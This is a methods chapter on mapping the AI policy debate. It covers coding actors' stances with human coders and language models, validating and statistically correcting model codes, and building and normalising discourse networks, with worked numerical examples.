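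The analyst can ask candidate coders to answer the codebook's questions for themselves before they see any texts. A general question about AI risk is less useful, since the answer doesn't reveal a view on specific measures such as licensing. The analyst then gives each passage to one coder who favours the measure and one who opposes it, neither of whom should work for the actor being coded. The team needs at least two coders on each side of every question, because with only one the analyst can't tell whether a difference in coding comes from politics or personal habit.

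Coders with opposing views will probably agree on most explicit demands. Van der Velden and colleagues found that readers across the political spectrum nearly always identified clearly stated positions and differed mainly on vaguer sentences. An analyst on a small budget could therefore use coders from one side for the clear passages and pay coders from both sides only for the doubtful ones.

Recruiting coders from both sides doesn't correct for an expectation that both sides share. Two signers of *The MisAnthropic Statement* could disagree about every law in the codebook and still read a hedged sentence from Anthropic with the same suspicion. For an actor that both sides view this way, the analyst has to rely on the mask and the label-swap test.

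## Coding with language models

A language model can code thousands of passages under the same written rules, cheaply enough that the analyst can recode everything whenever the codebook changes. It can also make the same mistake in all of them, and its errors may affect some actors more than others. The analyst should therefore treat the model as a new coder that has not yet passed a reliability test.

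### From codebook entry to prompt

Researchers should prompt the model to decide first whether a passage raises the policy question, and then which position the actor takes. Otherwise, the model has to assign a position even when the passage never mentions the measure.

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) studies the political positions in texts that developers use to train language models. Its prompt gives the model a document, a policy issue with a short description, and examples of support and opposition. The model first labels whether the document discusses the issue, with the warning that "a merely related topic does not count". It then labels the position as support, oppose or neutral, and may use support or oppose only if the text states or strongly implies that view.

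This prompt distinguishes silence from neutrality because "discussed" is a separate answer, but it still loses too much information for a study of actors' positions. "Neutral" covers both balanced arguments and the absence of a clear view, and there is no answer for conditional support. The prompt also instructs the model to omit any explanation, so nobody can see which sentence led to the code.

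A version for the liability question could read:

> Here is a passage in which the speaker's name has been replaced. Here is the codebook entry for LIABILITY, with its definition, exclusions and examples.
>
> 1. Does the passage raise this question? A related subject, such as fines when no harm has occurred, does not count. If it doesn't, answer "not raised" and stop.
> 2. Copy, word for word, the shortest stretch of the passage that shows the actor's position. For a mixed position, copy one stretch for each side.
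> 3. Choose one answer: support, oppose, conditional, mixed, no position.
> 4. If the answer is conditional, copy the condition.

The model quotes from the passage before it assigns a code, so it is less likely to pick a sentence to justify an answer it has already given. A simple program can then search the passage for the quoted words and reject any answer whose quotation isn't there. This catches invented quotations but not misread ones. If a model quoted Anthropic's sentence about laptop manufacturers and coded it as opposition to liability, the answer would pass the search, so a person still has to read a sample of the quotations.

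A second model is a weak substitute for that person. *Stakeholder Suite* (Chenene, Rouhier and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that the energy company ENGIE uses to map who argues what about its projects. One model extracts arguments with links to the source paragraphs, and another checks whether the paragraphs support them. On 739 test cases, the checking model caught 75% of the bad arguments but also rejected 55% of the good ones.

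Some tests of a prompt need no hand-coded texts. Halterman and Keith suggest asking the model which codebook entry a quoted definition comes from, having it code the codebook's own examples, and shuffling the order of the categories to see whether the codes change. With some hand-coded texts, the analyst can also replace the labels with meaningless ones such as LABEL_1, or swap them so that each has the wrong definition. A model that follows the definitions should code as accurately as before.

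Halterman and Keith ran the label tests on two models. Both did worse under both changes, which suggests that they relied on the ordinary meaning of the label. One coded a sentence in favour of education funding as support for welfare, although the entry explicitly excluded education. These were small models from 2024, and current ones probably follow definitions much better, but the tests are still worth running on words like "safety" and "open".

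### What to record

The analyst should save the exact model version, the date, the full prompt, the settings and the raw output. Settings include the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, and any limit on their length. Companies update commercial models without renaming them, so "coded with GPT" doesn't identify which version was used.

A model can also attach codes to the wrong actor. Gara (2026), in *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, had nine models rate political parties in the Middle East and North Africa. In the first version of the data, 154 of GPT's 961 ratings were attached to the wrong party because the model had returned identifiers that didn't match the rows it received. Gara could reassign them only because the model had also written a short reason for each rating that included the party's name. In a masked study the reasons would contain no names, but the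 quotation search would detect the same error, since words copied from one passage rarely appear in another.

### Testing the model against hand-coded passages

The main test compares the model's codes with those of trained people on a random sample that nobody used to improve the prompt. An overall score isn't enough, because accuracy can vary by issue. Ceron and colleagues tested their prompt on 200 hand-coded documents. For the model they chose, average precision (the share of a code's uses that are correct) ranged from 0.69 on law and order to 0.86 on migration. These figures are rough, because only 26 to 68 of the documents took a side on any one issue. The researchers also chose documents closely related to the issues, so the model might find more positions that aren't there in an ordinary corpus, where most texts are about something else.

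A model can also code one answer to a question more accurately than another. In a test of 350 arguments about one energy project, the model in Chenene and colleagues' system recognised 93% of the opposing arguments it had extracted for individual actors but 60% of the supporting ones. A map built from those codes would understate support for the project.

To map the AI debate, the analyst also needs these figures for each type of actor. Six questions and four types of actor make 24 combinations, so hand-coding 30 passages for each means coding 720 in total. If the model codes 24 of the 30 correctly, its true accuracy for that combination could plausibly be between 63% and 90%. That is precise enough to reveal a serious weakness, such as misreading half of all company statements on licensing. The analyst can sample rare combinations more heavily but must record each passage's chance of selection,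 because the correction described below depends on it.

### Repeated runs and panels of models

Running the same model twenty times measures only its consistency. A model that misreads "harmonised rules" as a call to override state laws will probably do so in nearly every run, so averaging the runs will not correct the mistake. At a temperature of zero, the runs may be almost identical. One study of responses to the EU's AI Act consultation found near-perfect consistency but weak validity.

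Several different models are a better check than one, since they don't share every quirk. Gara used nine models from eight laboratories in the United States and China. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.86 and stayed there as the panel grew from five models to nine. No independent human coders have checked the ratings yet, so the figure shows only that the models agree.

The nine models in the study rated the parties from memory, without reading any documents. In a pilot, one of the models also rated 117 items from cited party documents, and its new scores differed from its old ones by an average of 3.7 points on a 21-point scale. The average gap between one model and the others was only about 2 points, so reading the sources changed a model's answers more than switching to a competitor's model did. The pilot was small, but it is a strong reason never to ask a panel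 of models where Anthropic or MIRI stands without supplying the text, because the models may be agreeing on the actor's reputation rather than its actual position.

Models from different companies can share a bias even if the companies collected their training data separately. Ceron and colleagues compared four training datasets on eight policy issues, including three built for different models with no overlap in sources. The balance of support and opposition across the issues was nearly the same in all four, with correlations between 0.93 and 0.997. The models' stances also correlated strongly with those in their training data (0.88). The study covered only eight issues, and a model with a stance on migration may still code other people's stances fairly. Still, the results weaken the usual argument for using a panel of models, which is that they learned from different texts.

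A standard formula shows how much shared error costs. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ, then *n* models are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, nine models are worth 1.8 independent coders, and a hundred are worth just under two. If all the models also lean the same way on average, adding more of them doesn't reduce that lean at all.

A panel of models is most useful where the models give different answers. The models in Gara's panel differed most on Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the Islamist group that overthrew Syria's government and now rules the country. Five models rated the group strongly against "the regime" and four rated it strongly in favour. The models mostly had the same facts, but some took "the regime" to mean the old government and others the new one. Averaging the scores would have made the group look neutral. A question about "the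 bill" would cause the same problem after a major amendment if it didn't specify the version.

A panel can also disagree when categories overlap. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) built a tool that scores AI policy documents on their relevance to five themes: antitrust, industrial policy, national security, civil and human rights, and safety and security. It does not measure whether a document supports or opposes anything. The researchers sorted 883 US documents by leading theme three times, once each with their own tool, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. The totals were broadly similar for three of the themes, and the results differed mainly over whether documents belonged under safety and security or national security.

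Much of this comes from the scoring rules, which include cybersecurity in both themes. Across 20 documents that the researchers had chosen as good examples of safety and security policy, their tool gave national security a slightly higher average score than safety and security (54.7 against 53.3). Changing the model won't fix this, because the codebook doesn't clearly separate the two themes. Similar totals for the other themes also don't prove that the three systems agreed on individual documents.

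Carvão and colleagues also compared their tool with six commercial models on single policies, and concluded that the commercial models "flatten" complex laws. For the EU's Digital Markets Act, the tool scored antitrust at 50 and industrial policy at 39, while Gemini 3 Pro gave scores of 100 and 2.5, and Grok 4.1 gave 100 and 0. It isn't clear which result is better, because the study has no set of correct scores. The tool also measures similarity between texts, which the researchers acknowledge tends to push scores towards the middle. Analysts should be just as careful about treating one member of a panel as the standard for the rest.

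The analyst can let two or three models code every passage, then give human coders the passages on which the models disagree. People should also read a random sample of the passages on which the models agree, to catch any mistakes the models share.

### How coding errors create a difference between groups

Suppose an analyst has 1,000 statements on licensing from companies and 1,000 from universities. In truth, half of each group's statements support licensing and half oppose it. The model codes universities well but often takes companies' hedged support for opposition:

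| | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting statements | 500 | 500 |
| of which the model codes as support | 350 | 475 |
| Opposing statements | 500 | 500 |
| of which the model codes as support | 20 | 25 |
| Share that the model codes as support | 37% | 50% |
| Accuracy | 83% | 95% |

The model's overall accuracy is 89%, but the data show a false gap of 13 points between two groups that hold the same views. The margin of error is only about 4 points, so the gap would be highly significant in a standard test. Collecting more statements would shrink the margin of error but would not remove the gap.

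The general rule is

*q* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*,

where *q* is the share of statements coded as support, *p* is the true share, *s* is the proportion of supporting statements that the model codes correctly, and *f* is the proportion of opposing statements that it codes as support. For companies, *q* = 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.37. If *s* and *f* were the same for both groups, the errors could not create a gap, though they would shrink a real one by a factor of *s* − *f*. The false gap appears because the rates differ, which is why the test sample has to cover each type of actor.

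Errors of this kind matter even when the labels are mostly correct. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) reports a simulation in which the model's labels were 90% accurate, but the 95% confidence intervals calculated from them contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

### Correcting an estimate with a random hand-coded sample

Egami and colleagues propose a correction called design-based supervised learning. People code a random subsample of the texts, and the analyst uses the difference between their codes and the model's to adjust the results for the whole corpus. Each text *i* gets a corrected value:

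*Ỹ*ᵢ = *g*ᵢ + (*R*ᵢ/πᵢ)(*Y*ᵢ − *g*ᵢ).

Here *g*ᵢ is the predicted code, *Y*ᵢ is the human code, *R*ᵢ is 1 if a person coded the text and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the text's chance of entering the hand-coded sample. *R*ᵢ/πᵢ averages 1 over all the samples the analyst might have drawn. The two *g*ᵢ terms then cancel and leave *Y*ᵢ, so the estimate is right on average however bad the predictions are.

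In the licensing example, *g*ᵢ is the model's code, with 1 for support and 0 for opposition. People code 200 of the 1,000 company statements, so πᵢ = 0.2. A typical sample will contain 30 supporting statements that the model missed and 4 opposing ones that it coded as support. Each hand-coded statement represents five statements, so the correction is (30 − 4) × 5 = 130, which raises the model's count from 370 to the true figure of 500. For universities, the errors in the two directions cancel and the estimate stays at 50%.

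| Method | Companies | Universities | Gap, with 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's codes alone | 37% | 50% | 13 points (± 4) |
| 200 hand codes per group alone | 50% | 50% | 0 points (± 10) |
| Model's codes, corrected | 50% | 50% | 0 points (± 7) |

The corrected estimate has a wider margin than an estimate from the model's codes alone, but it is centred on the right answer. Adding the model's codes to the hand coding reduces the margin from 10 points to 7, and a more accurate model would reduce it further. These margins are calculated as if the statements were independent.

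The full method replaces the language model's raw code with a better prediction. The analyst fits a statistical model that predicts the human code from the language model's code and other information, such as the type of actor. To avoid overfitting, the analyst divides the texts into groups and predicts the codes in each group using human codes from the other groups. The analyst then uses the corrected values in place of the codes in an ordinary regression.

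Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same idea. To estimate a share, the analyst averages the model's codes over the whole corpus and adds the average difference (human code minus model code) in the random sample. For companies, this gives 0.37 + 0.13 = 0.50.

Both corrections need a hand-coded sample drawn at random from the whole corpus. A sample of texts from the spring won't correct the results for the autumn, and neither will a sample of whichever texts were easiest to find. The corrections also move the results towards the human codes, so if the coders share an expectation about companies, the corrected figures will reflect it.

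The corrected values also cannot be used to place a single actor on a map, because they are meaningful only when averaged. In the example, a supporting statement that the model missed gets a value of 5, and an opposing statement that it coded as support gets −4. Before a map shows a company as an opponent of licensing, a person should read the statements behind that code.

### Choosing the prompt that gives the wanted result

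An analyst who tries several models and prompts can keep the combination that produces the expected camps. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how easy this is in *Large Language Model Hacking*. They ran 37 coding tasks from published social science datasets through 18 models with five to seven prompts each. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis with the human labels and then with the labels from every combination of model and prompt.

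Where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination produced one in 94.4% of cases. Where the human labels did show a significant difference, at least one combination found none in 98.1% of cases, and at least one gave a significant result in the opposite direction in 68.3%. The number of combinations partly explains these rates. Each task had at least 90, and 90 independent tests with a 5% false-positive rate would give at least one false positive 99% of the time. But an analyst who can choose freely among combinations has the same opportunity to pick a false result. Even with only the seven best models, an analyst could create a false difference in about 70% of cases.

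The results for single combinations are more worrying, since they apply to honest analysts too. GPT-4o's labels produced a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none, about five times the nominal rate. The overall rate of wrong conclusions, counting every kind, ranged from 31% for the best models to 50% for the smallest. High accuracy didn't guarantee a correct conclusion, since some labels with an F1 of 0.93 on one task still led to the wrong one half the time. Strong agreement between human coders didn't predict a low error rate either.

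These rates depend on a strict definition of error. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the model's give 0.06, Baumann and colleagues count a wrong conclusion, although the two results are nearly the same. Errors were most common close to the significance threshold. The rates may also be too low for a map of the AI debate, because the researchers removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed, and such a map has to deal with many of these. The models are also old by now. Stronger ones probably make fewer errors, but researchers can still try a dozen prompts and report only one.

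Baumann and colleagues also tested 21 ways of using human labels to reduce the errors. Using just 100 human labels and no model gave a false-positive rate of about 10%, compared with 30% or more for mixing human and model labels without a correction. Design-based supervised learning and a similar method reduced false positives but raised the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone gave the fewest errors overall.

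That result is less favourable to correction than the licensing example suggests. The example assumes a fairly accurate model and 400 hand codes for one comparison, and many of the real tasks were harder. How best to use a model depends largely on the size of the corpus. A map of forty organisations may rest on fewer than a thousand passages, in which case it is safer to have people code them all and use the model as an additional coder. Relying on a model is worth the trouble when there are tens of thousands of comments, too many for people to read.

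When a model does the main coding, the analyst should choose the combinations of model and prompt wording before seeing any results, and run them all. Three models with four wordings of each prompt, for instance, give twelve combinations. The study can then report the main result under each. If companies and campaign groups separate on licensing in eleven of the twelve, the choice of prompt is probably not the cause. If they separate in only three, the analyst could have published a map that shows the separation or one that doesn't, and readers should see both.

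## Building a discourse network

A discourse network links actors by their coded statements to show who sides with whom and on how many questions. Most researchers use the method Philip Leifeld formalised in a doctoral thesis on German pension politics. The arithmetic is simple, but a small change in the codebook can move an actor from one camp to another.

### From statements to two matrices

Leifeld starts from the four entries in each statement: actor, concept, agreement and date. Eder (2023), in a handbook chapter also called *Discourse Network Analysis*, gives an example. Eder coded 1,166 statements about Iraq that British members of Parliament made before the 2003 invasion. In one, Tony Blair said that force should be used if Saddam Hussein still did not cooperate. Eder recorded this as "T Blair", "war", "yes" and a date, plus Blair's organisation, the Cabinet.

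The example also shows how much can depend on a single entry. The chapter gives the date as 18 March 2002, a month before the first debate it covers, so the year is presumably a misprint for 2003. The same error in the data would put Blair's statement in 2002, when most of the active speakers still opposed war. The coding also loses the "if" in Blair's sentence, because agreement could only be entered as yes or no.

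The analyst then arranges the statements in two matrices with a row for each actor and a column for each concept. The first, *X*⁺, has a 1 wherever an actor supports a concept, and the second, *X*⁻, has a 1 wherever an actor opposes one. All other entries are 0. Here are the positions of four invented actors:

| Actor | Testing | Licensing | Preemption | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | + | + | − | + |
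| B | + | + | − | silent |
| C | + | − | + | − |
| D | − | − | + | silent |

Actor A's row is 1, 1, 0, 1 in *X*⁺ and 0, 0, 1, 0 in *X*⁻. Actor B says nothing about a halt, so B's entry for it is 0 in both matrices.

*Conditional*, *mixed* and *no position* are also coded 0 in both matrices, unless the analyst decides otherwise. An actor that negotiates over every bill may therefore end up with no links. Anthropic's two letters on SB 1047, one conditional and one mixed, would not connect it to anyone. In a second network, the analyst can count conditional and mixed positions for the side they lean towards.

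### Congruence, conflict and the difference

Two actors are congruent on a concept if both support it or both oppose it. Leifeld and Haunss (2010), in *A Comparison between Political Claims Analysis and Discourse Network Analysis*, count these agreements by multiplying each matrix by its transpose (the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged) and adding the results:

congruence = *X*⁺(*X*⁺)ᵀ + *X*⁻(*X*⁻)ᵀ.

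The multiplication compares every pair of rows and counts the columns in which both have a 1. Conflict counts the concepts that one actor supports and the other opposes:

conflict = *X*⁺(*X*⁻)ᵀ + *X*⁻(*X*⁺)ᵀ.

A and C, for example, agree on testing and disagree on the other three concepts. Their congruence is 1, their conflict is 3, and the difference is −2. The full results are:

| Pair | Congruence | Conflict | Difference | Average number of concepts | Difference, normalised |
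|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3.5 | 0.86 |
| A–C | 1 | 3 | −2 | 4 | −0.50 |
| A–D | 0 | 3 | −3 | 3.5 | −0.86 |
| B–C | 1 | 2 | −1 | 3.5 | −0.29 |
| B–D | 0 | 3 | −3 | 3 | −1.00 |
| C–D | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.29 |

Leifeld recommends subtracting conflict from congruence when two sides agree on many points and disagree on many others, because a network of agreements alone would join them in one coalition. In the example, congruence alone links C to the other three. After the subtraction, C's only positive link is to D.

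The difference between congruence and conflict is zero both for two actors who agree on five questions and disagree on five, and for two actors who have never discussed the same question. A study should therefore also publish congruence and conflict separately.

Analysts need both the congruence and conflict figures to distinguish actors who disagree from actors who address different issues. In *Policy Debates and Discourse Network Analysis* (2020), Leifeld asks whether separate clusters are in conflict (polarisation) or talk past each other (segregation). Suppose digital-rights groups write only about facial recognition, and existential-risk groups only about halting the training of larger models. They would form separate clusters with neither congruence nor conflict between them, so the network would contain no evidence that they disagree.

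Readers also can't tell from the links which concepts produced them. In *Identifying coalitions / One-mode congruence networks*, a thread on a network software forum, Hendrik (2024) asked how to find the statements behind the coalitions in a congruence network. Another user, Kimmo Elo, replied that the matrix for such a network only counts agreements, and advised going back to the table of actors and concepts. Published maps should include that table, since readers can calculate the links from it but can't recover it from the links.

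### Allowing for actors who say more

An actor that comments on everything will agree with almost everyone about something. When Leifeld drew the network of the German pension debate for the first half of 2000, ministries and political parties clustered at the centre and no coalitions were easy to see. Ministries speak often because they are in charge, and parties contain people with different opinions. Leifeld grants that this pattern can be a finding in its own right, but to look for groups with similar preferences, he divides the weight of each link by the average number of different concepts that the two actors address. Several coalitions became visible when he redrew the pension network this way.

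The last column of the table above shows the differences after the same division. A–D and B–D both had a score of −3, but B–D is now the stronger conflict, at −1.00 against −0.86. Each pair disagrees on every question that both actors discuss. The A–D score is weaker only because A also wants a halt, on which D has said nothing, so D's silence slightly reduces the measured conflict.

Dividing by the number of concepts that both actors address would remove this effect and give −1.00 for both pairs. But it would also give the maximum score to two actors who have only one concept in common, so an analyst who uses it needs to set a minimum number of shared concepts.

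The choice of divisor matters most when one actor is much more active than the other. Suppose a company takes a position on twenty concepts and a small charity on two, and they agree on both of the charity's concepts. Leifeld's normalised link divides their congruence, 2, by their average number of concepts, 11, which gives 0.18. He also describes cosine similarity, which divides by the square root of the product of the two totals and gives 0.32, and the Jaccard measure, which divides by the number of positions that at least one of them holds and gives 0.10. All three scores are low even though the company agrees with the charity on every concept the charity has discussed.

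Software can also use the term "normalisation" for a different rule. *dna.network*, a help page for an older version of Leifeld's R package, describes dividing by the average number of statements instead of concepts. If A made each of its four points ten times and B made each of its three once, the average would be 21.5 statements. A link of 3 would then shrink to 0.14 instead of 0.86, only because A repeated itself. Writing only "we normalised the network" therefore doesn't give readers enough detail to reproduce it.

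### Repetition, dates and thresholds

Leifeld usually counts a position once per period, however often the actor repeats it. In newspapers, the number of repetitions depends largely on how often journalists contact the actor. Matrix multiplication would also magnify the repetitions. If actor A supported testing ten times and actor B five times, raw counts would give a link of weight 50 for a single shared position.

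If an actor both supported and opposed a concept in the same period without clearly changing sides, the analyst can keep only the more frequent position or enter a 1 in both matrices. The second option at least keeps the contradiction in the data.

Dates matter because the same words can refer to different proposals at different times. Leifeld gives the example of two actors who call for higher emission standards twelve years apart, after the standards have changed. Similarly, "a pause" could mean one thing in 2023 and another in 2026. One of Leifeld's solutions is a moving time window, which links two statements only if they fall within a set number of days of each other. A 30-day window gives full weight to statements 30 days apart but none to those 31 days apart. The other solution avoids this abrupt cutoff by gradually reducing a link's weight as the time between statements grows. If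 the weight declined by about 1% a day, two statements ten days apart would have 90% of the full weight, and two statements a year apart less than 3%.

Both methods assume that statements become less comparable as the time between them grows, which suits a conversation better than settled convictions. Two organisations that have opposed licensing for years agree about it even if they never speak in the same month. Fixed periods usually work better for mapping positions. Eder used two, separating the Iraq debates of 2002 from those of 2003. In the first period, most of the active speakers formed one cluster that opposed war, and in the second there were two clusters, one for war and one against. A single network for both years would have mixed the earlier consensus with the later split.

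Thresholds remove weak links from a drawing of the network so that people can read it. Leifeld's pension data contain 7,249 statements by 246 organisations on 68 concepts. With a threshold of 0.6, the network breaks into two main coalitions and two smaller ones. Lower thresholds show how the coalitions are connected but make them harder to pick out. Leifeld has no general rule for choosing a threshold and recommends using one only for display, since programs that detect groups can work with all the links.

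Readers judge the number of camps from the drawing, which depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the four-actor network has one alliance, between A and B, and two unconnected actors. At 0.2, it has two alliances. Leifeld set a separate threshold for each year when he compared pension coalitions over time. This makes each drawing clearer but the comparison less reliable, since a coalition may seem to dissolve only because the threshold rose. The analyst should use the same threshold throughout or show each period at several thresholds.

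### How the codebook can choose an actor's side

Suppose the analyst finds four concepts too many and merges testing and licensing into "regulation". A and B support both, and D opposes both, so they are easy to recode. C supports testing and opposes licensing, so the coder has to choose:

| Pair | Separate concepts | "Regulation", C coded + | "Regulation", C coded − |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 3 | 2 | 2 |
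| A–C | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| A–D | −3 | −2 | −2 |
| B–C | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| B–D | −3 | −2 | −2 |
| C–D | 1 | 0 | 2 |

If the coder chooses +, C has no positive link to anyone and looks like a neutral actor between two sides. If the coder chooses −, C becomes D's firm ally, and their normalised link rises from 0.29 to 0.80. C's views are the same in every column, so the codebook determines which side C appears to take.

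A rule that keeps the more frequent answer makes an actor's position depend on which issue is salient, although the rule looks more objective. If C has made six statements for testing and four against licensing, it counts as a supporter of regulation. If a licensing bill then comes up and C makes five statements against it, C counts as an opponent, even though its views haven't changed. Entering C in both matrices avoids this. Its links are then −2 with A, −1 with B and 1 with D, the same as before the merger, although the reader can no longer see why.

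Splitting a concept can move C the other way. Suppose the codebook has separate questions about testing for biological, cyber and autonomy risks, and each actor answers all three as it answered the original testing question. C's link with B rises from −1 to 1, and its link with D falls from 1 to −1. C changes camps because testing counts three times and licensing only once. An analyst who knows more about one subject tends to write more questions about it, and so gives it more weight without meaning to.

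The analyst can find links that depend on such choices by leaving out one concept at a time and recalculating. The A–B link is at least 2 whichever concept is left out. The C–D link falls to zero if either licensing or preemption is left out, so this evidence doesn't justify describing C and D as a coalition.

Merging actors can mislead in the same way. Leifeld and Haunss studied the European conflict over software patents, using 277 claims from newspapers in four countries. When they treated each political group in the European Parliament as one actor, the two largest groups seemed to connect supporters and opponents of patents. When they separated individual members and periods, the connection disappeared. Each group contained both supporters and opponents, but no member took positions from both camps. A university or a large AI company could also look like a mediator if its staff disagree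 in public and the analyst records only their employer.

### Attention and consensus

Some networks, such as Lemke and colleagues' networks of the German AI debate, link actors whenever they mention the same issue, and so show shared attention but not agreement. In terms of the two matrices, such a network adds congruence and conflict instead of subtracting one from the other:

(*X*⁺ + *X*⁻)(*X*⁺ + *X*⁻)ᵀ = congruence + conflict.

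Among the four actors, this gives A and C a link weight of 4 and every other pair a weight of 3. A and C have the strongest link even though they disagree on three of the four questions.

In the patent conflict, both sides talked about innovation. Supporters argued that companies would not invest without patents, while opponents argued that patents would hurt the small firms that do much of the innovating. A network based on topics alone would have linked the two sides. Leifeld and Haunss separated them by recording whether each argument was for or against patents, and found no overlap between the two coalitions.

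The absence of overlap between the two sides shows that actors were consistent about patents, but it can't show that they had no common ground. The sign stood for the speaker's view of patents, so a consistent opponent got a minus for every argument and a consistent supporter got a plus. The two could not have been congruent on any argument, even if they had said the same thing about small firms. An analyst who codes arguments about AI should record agreement with the argument itself and code the actor's position on the law as a separate concept.

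A concept that everyone supports causes the opposite problem. Suppose the codebook adds "AI companies should take safety seriously", and all four actors agree. Every congruence score rises by 1, which links A and B to D for the first time. In a debate with forty actors, one such concept links all 780 pairs of actors. Subtracting conflict helps but doesn't remove the effect, because every difference still rises by 1. B and C, who were mild opponents at −1, move to 0.

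In Eder's Iraq data, supporters and opponents of the war agreed in 2003 that Saddam Hussein's regime was a humanitarian threat. Eder concludes that the Cabinet used this argument to win the debate, so the agreement was politically important. But a link between two speakers who both made this argument doesn't show whether they wanted to invade.

The analyst could drop every concept on which more than, say, 90% of the actors agree, as long as they set the threshold before anyone sees the map. But a network built only from disputed questions exaggerates how divided the actors are. It is more honest to publish the map both with and without the consensus concepts, and to list those concepts beside it.

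### Extracting the network automatically

Coding thousands of articles by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate the work. In *Integrating Manual and Automatic Annotation for the Creation of Discourse Network Data*, Haunss, Kuhn and colleagues (2020) had a program suggest which passages in German newspaper articles on migration contained political claims. In a test, it found 77% of the claim text, but only 39% of what it marked was correct. People still had to add the actors and their positions. With the suggestions, annotators missed fewer claims but worked only about 10% faster, a gain that was not statistically significant.

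These errors affected the network less than the individual claims. In 40 articles, the program found 77% of the links between actors and claims, including every link that appeared on at least two different dates. Newspapers repeat claims, so a program that misses a claim in one report may find it in another. But if the program misses an actor quoted only once, that actor is left out of the network, which is a serious loss if the network is meant to include smaller firms and lesser-known groups.

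Angst, Müller and Walker (2025), in *Automated extraction of discourse networks from large volumes of media data*, automated the actors and positions as well. They began with 1.9 million Swiss newspaper articles from 2012 to 2024, kept 139,473 that concerned Zürich, and divided them into about a million paragraphs. Four further stages turned the paragraphs into a network of the debate on sustainable transport:

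| Stage | Method | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Find relevant paragraphs | A classifier trained on hand-labelled paragraphs | Precision 0.88, recall 0.81 |
| Find the topic | Keyword rules for seven topics, each tied to one policy belief | No score reported |
| Find the organisation | A name-recognition program, then rules that match variants of a name | No score reported |
| Find the stance | A small German language model with a chain of prompts | Precision 0.64, recall 0.60 |

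Recall is the share of true cases that the program finds. At the last stage, the model first determined whether the organisation expressed a view, then summarised it, and finally labelled the stance as support, opposition or irrelevant. Angst and colleagues replaced each organisation's name with "Organization X". The result was 7,314 stances by 169 organisations: 3,968 in support, 1,129 in opposition and 2,217 irrelevant.

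Errors accumulate because each stage works only on what the previous one passes along. The first filter finds 81% of relevant paragraphs. If the two stages with no reported score each found 90% of what they should (an invented figure), and the model then coded 60% of stances correctly, only about 39% of the original statements would reach the network with the correct code. This assumes that errors at each stage are independent. If long, hedged paragraphs cause errors at every stage, statements from actors who write that way will be missed or miscoded most often.

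The model was weakest at coding opposition, where mistakes do particular damage. If it coded D's opposition to testing as support, the A–D and B–D links would each go from −3 to −1, and the C–D link from 1 to 3. That one wrong code out of fourteen would change half the links in the network. In a network of forty actors, a single reversed code can alter 39 links. Agreement on individual codes therefore doesn't fully measure how reliable the network is, and Leifeld's 2020 article lists better reliability measures for discourse networks among the unsolved problems.

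Angst and colleagues' main finding is that pooling stances over time makes up for much of the inaccuracy of automatic coding. They compared the automatic network with one based on hand-coded stances. When they compared individual links, the scores were between 0.5 and 0.6. When they combined all the stances in a window of one to eight years and kept each organisation's most frequent stance on each belief, the scores rose to about 0.9 or higher. The pooled network reproduced the main trends over time and largely identified the same leading voices.

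The test covered only the part of the debate that appeared in both networks, so organisations or statements that the earlier stages had missed did not lower the score. Pooling also works only if the errors are unbiased, a condition that Angst and colleagues state in their hypothesis. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the model gets each stance right 60% of the time, independently. The majority answer across 25 stances will be right about 85% of the time. If the model codes opposition correctly only 40% of the time, the majority answer across 25 opposing stances will be right about 15% of the time.

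Long windows suit beliefs that change slowly, such as whether a city should have fewer parking spaces. They would hide much of the change in the AI debate, where company leaders changed their position on a slowdown within a week in September 2026. The Swiss researchers acknowledge that faster debates need shorter windows, and that these work only if each contains enough text.

Angst and colleagues used a small language model, and a current one would probably judge stances better. But it wouldn't fix a keyword rule that misses a topic or a name rule that confuses a company with its trade association, so each stage needs its own test. Building and testing the stages takes so much work that Angst and colleagues recommend hand coding for most one-off studies. Automation makes more sense for a map that someone intends to update for years.

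## Placing actors on a scale from their texts

A discourse network shows which actors agree, but not how far apart the others are. Scaling estimates that distance by giving each actor an *ideal point*, a position on a scale of policy preference. Researchers first estimated ideal points from lawmakers' votes. They can also use texts to place people who don't vote on legislation. *Text-Based Ideal Points* (Vafa, Naidu and Blei, 2020) does this for election candidates. Almost no one in the AI debate votes on legislation, although some organisations have recorded positions on bills that can be used in place of votes.

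### What a single line assumes

A scale assumes that one dimension orders the actors. On each question there should be a single point on the line where answers change from opposition to support. Here are actors A and C from the invented network, with a newcomer, E:

| Actor | Testing | Licensing | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | + | + | + |
| C | + | − | − |
| E | − | − | + |

E wants governments to halt frontier training. It opposes testing and licensing because it thinks they would make models that nobody should build seem respectable. E disagrees with both A and C on testing, so it must be at one end of the line. A is likewise alone on licensing, and C is alone on the halt, so each of them must also be at an end. A line has only two ends, so no order fits all three questions. A scaling program will still return three numbers, because it finds the best available fit even if that fit is poor.

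Policy documents often cover several disputes at once. Egerod (2016), in *Poisson Scaling of Interest Group Positions from Text in EU Consultations*, hand-coded the responses to three consultations on financial rules and found five, six and nine separate issues in them. Egerod then combined the issues into one axis from less to more regulation, and called this imperfect. The call for papers for the ECPR panel *Innovative Computational Methods for Interest Group Research* (2025) still listed the question of whether consultation responses fit on a single dimension as a key challenge.

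### Wordscores: the analyst chooses the ends

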